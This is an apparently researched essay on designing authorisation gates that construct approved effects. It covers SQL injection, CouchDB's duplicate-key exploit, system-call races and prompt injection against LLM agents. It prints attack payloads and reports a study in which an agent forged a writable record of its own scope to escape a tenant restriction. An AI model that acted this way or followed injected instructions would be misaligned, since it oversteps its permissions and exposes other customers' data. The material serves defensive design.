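# Authorisation gates that build the effect they approve instead of inspecting bytes they are handed

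## What an authorisation gate does, and two ways to build one

An authorisation gate is the trusted part of a computer system that decides whether to allow an action that an untrusted program requests. A hardware wallet that signs a cryptocurrency payment only after its owner presses a button is a gate. So is the layer between an AI agent and a company's mail server that holds a message until a rule or a person approves it. The code between a visitor's input and the database in a web application is also a gate.

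The untrusted program, such as a web page, a wallet's front end or a language model, is the *proposer*. It asks for an *effect*, a change in the world such as a payment, a deleted file or a sent message. The gate permits or refuses the effect, and an *executor*, such as a payment network, an operating system or a database, carries out permitted effects. An attacker can take control of an honest proposer, for example by breaking into a front end's server or by getting a model to read a web page containing malicious instructions. The gate cannot distinguish a compromised proposer from a trustworthy one, so it has to treat every proposer as hostile.

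The gate must guarantee that the effect that happens is the one that it, or the person behind it, approved. A good policy is not enough, because a gate can apply flawless rules to a payment of 10 euros and still fail if the executor then pays out 10,000. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the requirement to the correctness of a compiler, whose output must behave as the source program prescribes. The property in that paper starts from what the user meant, whereas a gate can only cover the stretch from approval to execution. The approved effect must also be definite. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* give the instruction "fix grades and notify everyone" as a bad case, because the agent works out the targets, values and recipients while it runs, so whoever approved the instruction never approved any particular grade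 or email.

### The reference monitor

The idea of placing a small trusted checker between programs and the resources they use goes back to the *reference monitor*, which *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study's panel worried most about the "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who could write and run his own programs. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with users and programs as rows, resources as columns, and privileges such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

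Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough that its analysis and tests can be shown to be complete. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the first and third requirements themselves. Later writers use the term *trusted computing base* for everything that has to work correctly for the security claim to hold, and Anderson's third requirement amounts to keeping that base small.

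Anderson's example of a failure is the HIS 635, a Honeywell mainframe. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But for input and output the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the check suspended, which broke the rule that the check always runs. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. Anderson did not think that hiring people to attack the system could replace verification. If they fail to break in, the owner learns only that the security of the system is unknown, and in 1972 no known team had failed.

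Anderson's monitor checked the act itself, a reference that the machine was about to make, which is an advantage most gates lack. A gate over payments, queries or commands usually receives a description of the act, in bytes that another program will interpret later. Two designs deal with this differently. An *inspecting gate* reads finished bytes from the proposer and either refuses them or lets them run unchanged. A *constructing gate* takes a *request*, a small typed message that names an effect and supplies the values the proposer may choose. It then builds the effect itself, and runs or signs only what it built.

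### One database query, handled both ways

Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by pasting the visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language of database queries:

```sql
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '<input>'
```

A visitor who types `tom` gets Tom's balance. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web-security foundation, considers a visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` instead. Pasted in, that gives:

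```sql
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

In this example of SQL injection, the visitor's first quotation mark closes the name, and the rest of the input becomes part of the query's logic. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns every balance.

The inspecting response keeps the pasted string and checks it before it runs. A crude version scans for suspicious marks and words. It rejects names such as O'Brien and misses any attack spelled in a way the scanner's author did not anticipate. Escaping is more careful. The program rewrites each quotation mark in the input, usually by doubling it, so that the database reads it as part of the name. Escaping repairs input that a pure inspecting gate would refuse, but both depend on the checker and the database finding the end of the name in the same place.

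That assumption has failed even for escaping code written by the database's own makers. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), an advisory from the project behind the widely used open-source database, lists four of its own quoting functions that failed to neutralise quotation syntax in text with invalid character encoding. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), the account by the security firm that found the flaw, traces it to a mismatch between how the escaping routines handled invalid characters and how psql, PostgreSQL's interactive command tool, processed the bytes inside them. An attacker could use the mismatch to inject SQL and, because psql also accepts a command that runs programs on the underlying machine, could then run anything there. Rapid7 found the flaw while studying attacks on BeyondTrust's remote-access products, and in every scenario it tested, a working attack needed this flaw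 as well as BeyondTrust's own. The attack required the application to pass the escaped text to psql, but an application that did so could be open to attack even if its author had used the official function exactly as intended.

A flaw in PHP's driver for the Firebird database is similar. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-14179 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the driver stopped copying a quoted string at a zero byte, which dropped the closing quotation mark. The database then read the SQL that followed as part of the string. Cases like this, in which two programs interpret the same bytes differently, are called parser disagreement.

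The constructing response is the *prepared statement*. The programmer writes the query in advance and leaves a numbered blank where the name will go:

```sql
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = $1
```

PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions*, a chapter of the database's manual, describes the two calls involved. The first sends the query text, which contains no visitor input, and the server stores it as a named prepared statement. The second sends that name and, separately, the values for the statement's blanks. The server does not interpret these values as commands, so if a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, it searches for a user with that exact name and presumably finds none. The programmer can also fix the type of each blank, so that a blank for a number takes only a number. A prepared statement holds exactly one command, whereas the manual's plain function for running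 queries accepts several in one string, separated by semicolons.

Official advice favours this approach. OWASP ranks escaping last of its four defences, marks it "strongly discouraged" and does not guarantee that it stops every injection. In their *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI tell software makers to use parameterised queries with prepared statements. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert to urge manufacturers to eliminate*, the alert also describes cleaning up the input as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often open to bypass. CISA says in a later alert (2024) that clearly separating the user's input from the contents of the command has long been enough to prevent operating-system command injection.

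Prepared statements have two limits that matter for gates in general. First, their blanks take only data. A table name or sort direction is part of the command, so PHP's manual tells programmers to check such parts against a list of allowed values. OWASP's version is closer to construction, because the program turns the visitor's choice of sort order into a true-or-false value and then writes `ASC` or `DESC` itself. Second, some libraries offer the interface of a prepared statement but paste the values into a string behind it, so a program that relies on one of them is relying on escaping again. *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements* (hashkitten, 2025) describes a competition puzzle in which players had to inject SQL into PHP code that escaped everything correctly and used prepared statements.

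### The confused deputy

Inspection has a second weakness, which concerns authority more than parsing. It is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it a licence to write to any file there, so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX and which the user had no right to write to. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

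Hardy describes the problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse files in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would hold more. Tymshare's rule for when a program may open a file eventually grew to fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a working program.

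Hardy argues that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence its operators had given it, and had no way to state which it meant to use for a particular file. A file name is only text and carries no authority. Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler the capability for the file that is to receive it. He has no capability for the billing file, so he cannot give the compiler one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave what they call the first formal characterisation of freedom from such attacks, and proved that access-control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different.

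Hardy wrote about files rather than signatures, but a gate that signs whatever bytes it receives is in the same position as his compiler. It holds its owner's key, which gives it authority the proposer lacks. The proposer supplies the text that designates the effect, and the gate's signature makes that text valid. A payment network that accepts any correctly signed payment is like Tymshare's operating system, which allowed the compiler's write because the compiler held the licence. Any inspection the gate does before signing closely resembles scanning file names for SYSX. A gate that forwards an agent's shell command under a company account has the same problem without any cryptography.

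Construction removes only part of this problem. The gate no longer approves text that it has to interpret, but the prepared statement above will still fetch the balance of whichever customer the visitor names. OWASP warns that an attacker can exploit this by replacing one legal value with another that the application may read but the attacker may not. Similarly, a constructing gate that pays any account number in the request is still a deputy that a proposer can misuse. Much therefore depends on which values the proposer supplies.

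### The principle and its two conditions

The principle behind the constructing gate has two conditions:

1. Untrusted input may choose among effects that the trusted side has defined, and may fill in values that the trusted side permits. It may do nothing else.
2. Only bytes that the trusted side wrote reach the executor.

A gate can satisfy either condition alone and still be unsafe. For example, a gate might receive a typed request together with the proposer's finished transaction, check the request, and then sign the transaction. It nominally meets the first condition but breaks the second. Another gate might have a request type called `run_query` whose single field holds a string of SQL. This gate may assemble the final message to the database itself, but the proposer has written everything in it that matters, so "choosing among effects" means choosing anything the database can do.

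In the second condition, "wrote" means that the trusted side writes everything the executor interprets as an instruction, and encodes the permitted values itself. When a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1` into a site that uses prepared statements, those characters still reach the database, but as a value in a slot that the program chose and the database never interprets as a command.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, arrive at nearly the same design for AI agents, and cite both Anderson and parameterised queries as precedents. In their scheme, the language model proposes an action from a finite list, with typed parameters. A fixed policy checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed action into the real tool call. The model never writes a raw call to a privileged tool. They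 offer a theorem that no output of the model can cause a denied or unlisted action, provided that the checker is correct and nothing bypasses it. The theorem is close to true by definition, and as stated it omits the condition that the adapter must build the action the checker allowed. Most of the difficulty of construction is probably in that adapter. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover harmful uses of permitted actions, so an agent allowed to send email can still send a harmful one.

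The executor can also break the guarantee. Qu and colleagues give the example of a third-party image-generation tool with hidden code that reads the user's private login key and sends it to a remote server. The theft would happen even if the gate built the call to that tool perfectly.

A constructing gate also needs a parser to read the request, and that parser can have bugs. However, the gate's designer chooses the request format and can keep it to a handful of fields, while an inspecting gate has to understand all of SQL, or all of a shell's syntax, exactly as the executor does. A person can thoroughly test a reader for six typed fields, which helps meet Anderson's third demand. The request is also never executed. If the gate misreads it, the gate builds the wrong effect from its own list, which can do damage, such as paying the wrong payee, but the proposer's bytes still do not run. After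 reading a request correctly, the gate must still decide whether to grant it. The UT Austin slides put separate checks after the format check: whether the named objects exist, whether this proposer may ask for this effect, and whether a human accepted this exact one.

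## How an inspecting gate approves one thing while another happens

The bytes that an inspecting gate approves can still have an effect it did not approve, for three reasons. The executor may interpret the bytes differently from the gate. The bytes may change after the gate has checked them. Or they may contain a name, such as a file path, that the executor looks up itself and that leads to a target the gate did not approve. Each has caused security holes in ordinary software.

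### Two readings of the same bytes

CouchDB is a database that stores documents in JSON, a text format in which an object is a list of names with values. Most of its code is in Erlang, but its validation scripts, which run whenever someone creates or changes a document, are in JavaScript. The script that guards the database of user accounts lets a newcomer create an account but refuses a document in which the newcomer claims a special role, such as administrator. The script is an inspecting gate because CouchDB stores the approved document exactly as the newcomer sent it.

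In 2017 Max Justicz found a way past the script. His account, justi.cz's *Remote Code Execution in CouchDB* (2017), describes an attacker who sends a document like this one:

```json
{
  "type": "user",
  "name": "oops",
  "roles": ["_admin"],
  "roles": [],
  "password": "password"
}
```

The name `roles` appears twice. JavaScript's parser keeps only the last value for a repeated name, so the script received an empty list of roles and approved the document. The Erlang parser kept both values, and the rest of CouchDB looked up fields with a function that returned the first, so the new user was an administrator. An administrator could configure CouchDB to launch a program of their choice, which usually made it easy to run commands on the server. The advisory *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), from the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains CouchDB, rates the flaw critical and lists every version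 up to then as affected.

CouchDB's administration screen also parsed documents in JavaScript, so an administrator who looked up the new account there would have seen an empty `roles` field and been misled just as the script was. The signers in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit also approved something other than what their screens showed. Justicz first believed the CouchDB flaw exposed the main registry of npm, which distributes JavaScript packages, but he later corrected this. The registry had used its own login system since 2015, and only a secondary database was affected.

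Neither parser broke the JSON standard. In *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259), Bray (2017) writes that the names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which in internet standards is a recommendation, not a requirement. Bray says that software receiving repeated names behaves unpredictably. Many parsers return only the last value, some report an error, and some return every pair. In *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, Hatlen (2017) reported that the database MySQL kept the first value and discarded the rest.

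In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013), who wrote the original JSON specification, wanted to ban repeated names but thought it was too late. He suggested instead that parsers should reject them, and that any parser that doesn't must use the last value. Bray's 2017 standard contains no such rule. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) include a complaint that even recommending against repeated names contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel JSON standard that allows them. The complaint was rejected within a day.

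Parsers can disagree about numbers as well as repeated names. Bray allows them to limit the range and precision of numbers, and much software stores every number in a format that is exact for whole numbers only up to 2^53 − 1, about 9 quadrillion. Such software reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, while a program with exact integers reads it correctly, so a gate and a payment system could disagree about an amount. Bray also warns that some programs treat `a\\b` and `a\u005Cb` as different names, although both spell the same one. A gate with that fault could miss a forbidden field if the proposer spelled its name unusually. AI agents often send their tool calls as JSON, and researchers have measured disagreement among the parsers of those calls too.

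XML signature wrapping, a related attack that McIntosh and Austel described in 2005, works even when the signature checker and the application both parse the document correctly, because they look at different parts of it. A signed XML document contains a signature and a reference, usually an identifier, to the part that the signature covers. The attacker takes a validly signed document, moves the signed part to a place that the application ignores, and puts a forged part where the original was. The signature checker follows the identifier, finds the original intact and accepts the document. The application looks for the part by its position, so it acts on the forgery.

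Network intrusion detection systems, which read copies of network traffic and raise an alarm when they recognise an attack, had similar trouble in the 1990s. They only monitor traffic, so they are not gates, but they have to do the same reading as a gate. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four popular products with an attack on web servers that contained the string `phf`. Data crosses a network in packets, which the receiving machine reassembles. If the monitor is laxer than the target and accepts packets that the target discards, the attacker can insert letters that only the monitor reads, so that it reassembles `pleasedontdetectthisforme` while the target reassembles `phf`. If the monitor is stricter and discards a packet that the target accepts, the attacker can hide part of the attack in that packet.

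Networks can also split a packet into fragments, and an attacker can send overlapping fragments that contain conflicting data. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux and several other systems let newer data overwrite it in some overlaps. The same fragments therefore formed different messages on different machines, and a monitor had to know the target's operating system to reconstruct the right one. None of the four products Ptacek and Newsham tested detected the attack in any fragmentation test. Most of these failures were due more to flaws in the products than to the ambiguity of overlapping fragments, since even ordinary fragments sent in order got past all four. A vendor could fix those flaws, but better code alone could not determine how a target would interpret overlapping fragments.

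### A change between the check and the use

A gate that reads every byte exactly as its executor does can still approve the wrong thing if the bytes change afterwards. The clearest cases come from operating systems. To open a file or use the network, a program makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the problems encountered in building Janus, a tool that confines an untrusted program by checking its system calls. Janus pauses the program at each sensitive call, compares the arguments with a policy, and then either lets the kernel proceed or makes the call fail.

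When a program opens a file, the argument is the file's path. The text of the path sits in the program's own memory, and the kernel copies it only just before using it. Two processes that share memory can exploit the delay:

1. Process A asks to open the file whose path is stored at a certain place in memory. The text there is `/tmp/foo`.
2. Janus pauses A, reads `/tmp/foo`, finds that the policy allows it, and approves the call.
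3. Process B overwrites the text with `/etc/shadow`, the path of the file that holds the system's password records.
4. The kernel reads the text and opens `/etc/shadow` for A.

Unlike paths and network addresses, simple numerical arguments are generally safe from this, because the kernel copies them as soon as the program makes the call.

In 2007, Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* showed how reliably such attacks work. Watson attacked GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG, three systems that use *wrappers*, code that runs just before and after the kernel handles a system call. Wrappers resemble Anderson's reference monitor in that they run with the kernel's protection, every call goes through them, and they are fairly small. Watson calls the resemblance misleading because the wrapper checks one copy of an argument and the kernel then makes another, and nothing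 guarantees that the two match.

On a machine with one processor, the attacker needs the kernel to pause between the two copies. Watson forced a pause by arranging for part of the arguments to be moved from memory to disk. While the kernel waits for the disk, several million instruction cycles pass, which gives another process ample time to change what the wrapper has already checked. On a machine with two processors, one can run the system call while the other overwrites the argument, but the attacker has much less time. For GSWTK it was often between 5,000 and 15,000 cycles, or about 2 to 5 millionths of a second on Watson's machine, compared with over 100,000 cycles for Systrace, which hands each decision to a separate process. The shorter time gave GSWTK no practical protection, since Watson reports a success rate of 100 per cent across the systems he attacked.

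GSWTK came with 23 wrappers that could run on Unix systems. Watson tried his attacks on some, inspected the code of the others, and found 16 of the 23 vulnerable. One of the other seven refused all privileged operations, and another counted system calls. These two relied on the kernel's own record of a process's privileges and on the number that identifies the call, neither of which an attacker could change by writing to shared memory.

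Some of the attacks falsified records instead of gaining access. Sudo, a tool for running commands with another user's rights, had a pre-release mode that used Systrace to log each command. Watson made it log a false command line, which hid everything the attacker did next. A gate's log is therefore reliable only if the copy it logs matches the copy that runs.

Some wrappers replaced an unsafe argument with a safe one, much as a constructing gate might, but they put the safe value in memory that the untrusted program could also write to. Watson's attacking process watched for the replacement and overwrote it before the kernel read it. A constructing gate has the same weakness if the proposer can alter a value after the trusted side writes it and before the executor reads it.

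Garfinkel describes a sound repair in which Janus copies the arguments into kernel memory before checking them, and both Janus and the kernel then use that copy. The repair made up about a quarter of Janus's kernel module, which was under 2,000 lines. Attempts to protect the arguments in place did worse. CerbNG made the relevant memory read-only during a call, but Watson found several errors in its implementation. Even a correct version can break legitimate programs, because they may need to write to other data in the same block of memory.

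### Names that the executor looks up

A private copy keeps the text of a request from changing, but not what the text refers to. In a Unix file system, a symbolic link is an entry that redirects to another path. Garfinkel gives the example of a program that may write to `/tmp/foo` and `/tmp/bar` but may only read `/tmp/baz`. At the start, `/tmp/foo` is a link to `/tmp/bar`. The program requests write access to `/tmp/foo`, and Janus follows the link, finds that the policy allows both paths, and approves. Before the kernel acts, another process replaces the link with one of the same name that points to `/tmp/baz`. The kernel follows the new link and gives the program write access to a file it was only allowed to read, even though the bytes of the request never changed.

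Watson calls attacks like this *semantic* races, because the attacker changes what an argument means, and contrasts them with *syntactic* races, in which the attacker changes the argument itself. These races are hard to rule out one by one. *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (Wei and Pu, 2005) lists 224 pairs of file-system calls that may allow an attack between a check and a use, and reports previously unknown vulnerabilities in common programs such as the text editor vi.

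Garfinkel works through several repairs that fail. If Janus stops the program from creating links to files that it may not use freely, the program can still rename existing links. If Janus also forbids renaming links, the program can rename a whole directory and replace it with one that contains a suitable link. Janus could refuse any path that ends in a link and have the kernel refuse it as well, but a directory earlier in the path may be a link. Following all the links first and checking the final path also fails, because another process can turn that path into a link before the kernel opens it. Garfinkel doubts that any set of prohibitions alone can solve the problem in general. These repairs resemble Tymshare's growing list of conditions for opening a file.

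The gate can also go wrong when nothing changes between the check and the use. On Linux, `/proc/self/cwd` refers to the current directory of whichever process looks it up. If Janus looks it up, it gets its own current directory, not that of the program it is monitoring. Processes can also have different root directories, so the same full path can lead to one file for the gate and another for the program. Early versions of Janus worked out such paths themselves and made mistakes.

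A gate that keeps its own record of the executor's state has a similar problem. Janus recorded whether each socket (a network connection point) used TCP or UDP when the program created it, because a policy might let a web server offer a service over TCP only. A program could create UDP socket 6 and TCP socket 7, close 7, and then have the kernel make 7 a duplicate of 6. Janus's record still listed 7 as TCP, so Janus allowed the program to offer a UDP service on it. According to Garfinkel, experienced Unix programmers had written this code and others had read it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The fix was to get the socket's type directly from the kernel.

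Defaults also leave a choice to the executor. A program that wants to receive network connections may give the address 0.0.0.0, which means any address the machine has. Sysjail, a confinement tool built on Systrace, therefore had to replace this value with the one address the program was allowed to use. A gate that only compared addresses with a list of forbidden ones would let 0.0.0.0 through.

Sometimes the missing information is about the layout of the network, not the executor. Ptacek and Newsham point out that each network packet carries a limit on how many routers it may pass through. An attacker can set the limit so that a packet reaches the monitor but expires before it reaches the target. The packet is valid in every respect, and the monitor would need a map of the network to determine that the target will never receive it.

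The repairs that worked for Janus moved path lookup to whichever component would carry out the operation. Janus began having the kernel resolve each path on behalf of the monitored program, using the kernel's own code, which also removed several hundred lines from Janus. This gives the correct file at the time of the check, but another process can still change a link afterwards. Garfinkel also proposes barring the program from opening files itself and having a trusted proxy process open them instead. The proxy can follow a path one directory at a time in a way that other processes cannot subvert. It also removes the argument races described earlier, and Garfinkel reports promising results from preliminary experiments.

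The proxy is close to a constructing gate, since the program only requests a file and the trusted side performs the operation. But the proxy's safety depends on how it opens the file. A symbolic link can defeat even a constructing gate that writes every byte of a new command containing the path `/tmp/foo` and passes that command to another program.

### How far a better parser helps

A better parser in the gate would not have stopped Watson's attacks or the symbolic links, since in both cases the gate read the text correctly. It is a more plausible fix for cases like CouchDB's, but even there the gate has to agree with its executor, and a correct parser doesn't guarantee that. Both of CouchDB's parsers complied with the standard, yet they treated repeated names differently. Ptacek and Newsham report that 4.4BSD followed the standard's suggestion for overlapping fragments and Windows NT did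 not, so a monitor that followed the standard would misread traffic to Windows machines. A gate therefore has to match its executor's faults, and keep matching them when someone updates the executor. The Apache Software Foundation repaired CouchDB by making the Erlang parser take the last value of a repeated name, as JavaScript does, but this did not show that the parsers agree about everything else.

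Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and Locasto argue in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2013) that in general nobody can check such agreement. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by a grammar. In a *context-free* grammar, each rule says how to expand one symbol, regardless of the symbols around it. These grammars can describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets. The argument rests on a classical theorem that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether both define the same language.

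The proof uses the halting problem. For any computer program with a fixed input, one can write a context-free grammar that generates every string except a complete record, in a suitable encoding, of that program running and stopping. No such record exists if the program never stops, so the grammar generates all strings in exactly that case. An algorithm that could tell whether any two grammars generate the same strings could compare this one with a grammar that generates all strings, and so determine whether the program stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

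The theorem still allows one-sided checks. A tester can try every string on both grammars, in order of length. If the grammars differ, the search eventually finds a string that only one of them accepts. Otherwise it runs forever, and no number of matching results proves that the grammars agree.

A gate and an executor can sometimes be shown to agree. The theorem rules out a method that works for all pairs of grammars, but a proof may still exist for a particular pair. General methods also exist for simpler classes of language. For *regular* languages, which have no unlimited nesting, an algorithm can reduce each description to a smallest standard form and compare the two. Sénizergues proved in 1997 that equivalence is also decidable for *deterministic* context-free languages, which a parser can read from left to right without guessing. JSON's published grammar describes a language of this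 kind. For a message with six fixed-length fields, a programmer can establish agreement by careful reading and testing. The gate and the executor can also run the same parser code, but they must then keep the same version and settings.

The problem is in one respect harder than the theorem shows, because the theorem concerns only which strings a parser accepts. Both of CouchDB's parsers accepted the document with two `roles` fields, so a proof that they accepted the same language would not have revealed the flaw. A gate needs both parsers to extract the same values from every document that both accept. Sassaman and colleagues address this with the parse tree differential attack, in which the attacker looks for an input that two parsers both accept but break down into different structures.

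A gate can prevent many of these mismatches by refusing whatever the standard leaves open. According to Bray, all software matches the same values to the same names if the names are unique, and software that uses the common number format reads whole numbers up to 2^53 − 1 identically. A gate that refused repeated names, larger numbers and malformed text would have stopped Justicz's document. It would need a parser that reports repeated names, since many parsers discard them before the gate's own code runs. A gate can be this strict, whereas Ptacek and Newsham's monitors could not, because whatever a gate refuses never reaches the executor.

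Such a gate still relies on the executor to read each accepted value, as the proposer wrote it, the same way the gate did. Once the gate has reduced the document to a few unambiguous fields, it can write those fields to a new document with little extra work and pass that on instead. If CouchDB had stored a new copy written from what its JavaScript parser had read, the new account would have had a single, empty `roles` field.

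## Defining the requests and deciding who supplies each value

In the CouchDB attack, the newcomer's document could contain a `roles` field even though a newcomer had no right to choose a role. If the format for new accounts had held only a name and a password, and the server had written the empty list of roles itself, the disagreement between the two parsers would not have mattered. The designer of a constructing gate makes decisions like this for every effect, in four steps:

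1. List the effects that the task needs, and give each one its own request type.
2. Give each request type a closed schema, which is a list of permitted fields. The gate refuses a request that contains any other field.
3. Give every field the narrowest type that the task allows. An amount should be a whole number with a maximum, and a choice between three options should be a list of those three.
4. Assign every field a source, the party that may determine its value.

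Effects should often be narrower than existing tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that an email tool distinguish drafts from sent messages and internal recipients from external ones. If drafts and sent messages have separate request types, an operator can let an agent write drafts without giving it a way to send them.

Optional fields are a common gap in a schema. *SchemaCaps* (2026), a paper on tool updates that widen an agent's authority, points out that a schema doesn't show the defaults that a server configures or computes. A field the proposer leaves out can therefore still change the effect, so the gate should write out every value itself. An update can also make an object accept unlisted fields, so the designer has to repeat the four steps whenever a tool changes.

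A field's value can come from five sources: the proposer; the user; the session (the authenticated login under which the proposer runs); a trusted record that the proposer cannot change, such as an address book; or the gate itself, which can compute a value. The request schema has only the fields that the proposer or the user fills in, and the gate adds the others. The user's values often pass through the proposer, for example when someone tells an agent "pay my landlord 900 euros" and the agent writes the request. The gate must then check those values against something the user wrote or chose directly, such as the original instruction.

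This table applies the steps to two requests. The limits are only illustrations.

| Request | Field | Type and limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email with an attachment | Sender | Mailbox of the logged-in user | Session |
| | Recipient | Identifier of one address-book entry | User |
| | Recipient's address | Email address | Trusted record |
| | Subject | One line, at most 150 characters | Proposer |
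| | Body | Plain text, at most 10,000 characters | Proposer |
| | Attachment | Identifier of one stored file | User |
| | File name and contents | As stored | Trusted record |
| | Date and message number | Set at sending | Gate |
| Pay a saved payee | Customer and paying account | Account of the logged-in user | Session |
| | Payee | Identifier of one saved payee | User |
| | Payee's name and account number | As saved | Trusted record |
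| | Amount | Whole number of cents, 1 to 200,000 | User |
| | Currency | Currency of the paying account | Trusted record |
| | Payment reference | At most 18 letters, digits and spaces | Proposer |
| | Payment number | Unique number | Gate |

The user supplies the recipient and the payee because they determine where the message and the money go. Both are identifiers of existing entries, so the proposer cannot enter a new address or account number. The user also supplies the attachment, since sending the wrong file can leak a secret even if the recipient is correct. The gate takes the file's name from storage so that a proposer cannot label the payroll as a meeting agenda.

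The user has to state or confirm the amount of a payment, because an agent paying an invoice takes the amount from a document that an attacker may have written. The proposer may write the subject, the body and the payment reference, because writing them is often the point of using an agent. Their types still matter, because a line break in the subject of a raw email could start a new header that adds another recipient. A type that allows only one line prevents this. The gate generates the payment number, because a proposer that chose its own could make a new payment look like a repeat of an old one.

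The evidence on having a language model draw up this table is discouraging. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested defences in which the agent's own model writes the security rules. It used 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. The tests ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, Slack, banking and travel tasks while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Under Progent, a defence in which the model writes a policy for its own tool calls, attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. The policies were also too strict elsewhere, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 59.4 to 43.8 per cent. More capable models did not write significantly better rules.

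Software that only classifies the fields also makes mistakes. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested this approach on 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, and it missed 25.9 per cent of those that decide whom or what a call affects. A missed field skips the strict check. For a few dozen request types, a person can classify the fields by hand.

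### Identity and account come from the session

A tool for hotel managers might take a hotel's identifier as an argument, check that the login has access to that hotel, and return its reservations. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, argue that this check fails when the caller is a language model. The check relies on the calling program's source code to determine which hotel it names. The arguments a model supplies depend on everything it has read, so an attacker can influence them by hiding instructions in an email or a web page (prompt injection). If the login covers forty hotels, one successful injection can reach the data of all forty, and every check will pass. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, but its programmers could have written it to distinguish the user's authority from its own. Baig and colleagues argue that a model cannot reliably do this, because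 it receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

The remedy is to remove the argument that identifies the tenant (one customer of a shared service, here a hotel). The tool becomes `get_reservations(status, date_from, limit)`, and the server reads the hotel from a login token whose signature it has verified. In 41 trials that gave a model a plausible pretext to read another tenant's data, the model tried to do so in 26. A tool with a correctly validated tenant argument served all 26 requests. Without the argument, no call could request another tenant's data. However, in 12 of 56 trials the agent got around the restriction by forging a writable record of its own scope. Session data therefore enforces the restriction only if the agent cannot modify it.

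Some users need to switch between hotels. Baig and colleagues let an earlier tool list the hotels that the login covers, and the server checks the choice against that list. The user should make that choice, because an injection can still steer the model to any hotel on the list.

A tool call can also name the wrong tenant without an attacker. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a fault in which a model server reused stale cached text from a customer called ALPHA in a session belonging to BETA. The model then wrote a tool call naming ALPHA in all 10 runs. Each call passed validation because the schema accepted any string as `tenant_id`. No backend executed the calls, and the fault would have been harmless to a backend that took the tenant from BETA's login instead of from the call.

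The code that reads the session also needs care. An early version of Baig and colleagues' parser accepted digits from any script, so a group name written with Arabic-Indic digits led to the same tenant as the same name written with the digits 0 to 9, even though an administrator would have seen two different groups. The parser now accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros.

### Choosing from a fixed vocabulary

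The *finite action calculus* of Bhattarai and Vu is a formal version of such a request format. It consists of a finite set A of action types, a type system T for their parameters, a set P of policy rules, and a function σ that returns "allow" or "deny" for a given action, its parameters and the context, such as the caller's identity. The model proposes an action from A, and if σ allows it, a trusted adapter compiles it into a real tool call. Their example for a research assistant has six action types, including `ReadDoc(doc_id)` and `SendEmail(to, subject, body)`. If hidden text in a PDF causes the model to propose emailing a private login key to an attacker, σ returns "deny" because the key is labelled "confidential" and the policy forbids confidential content in emails.

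Only the action types are finite in this scheme. `SendEmail` is one entry in the vocabulary, but the model fills in its `to` field, which can hold any address. In the example, the protection comes from the label on the key. The vocabulary alone would not stop an attacker from getting the agent to send a customer an unlabelled lie.

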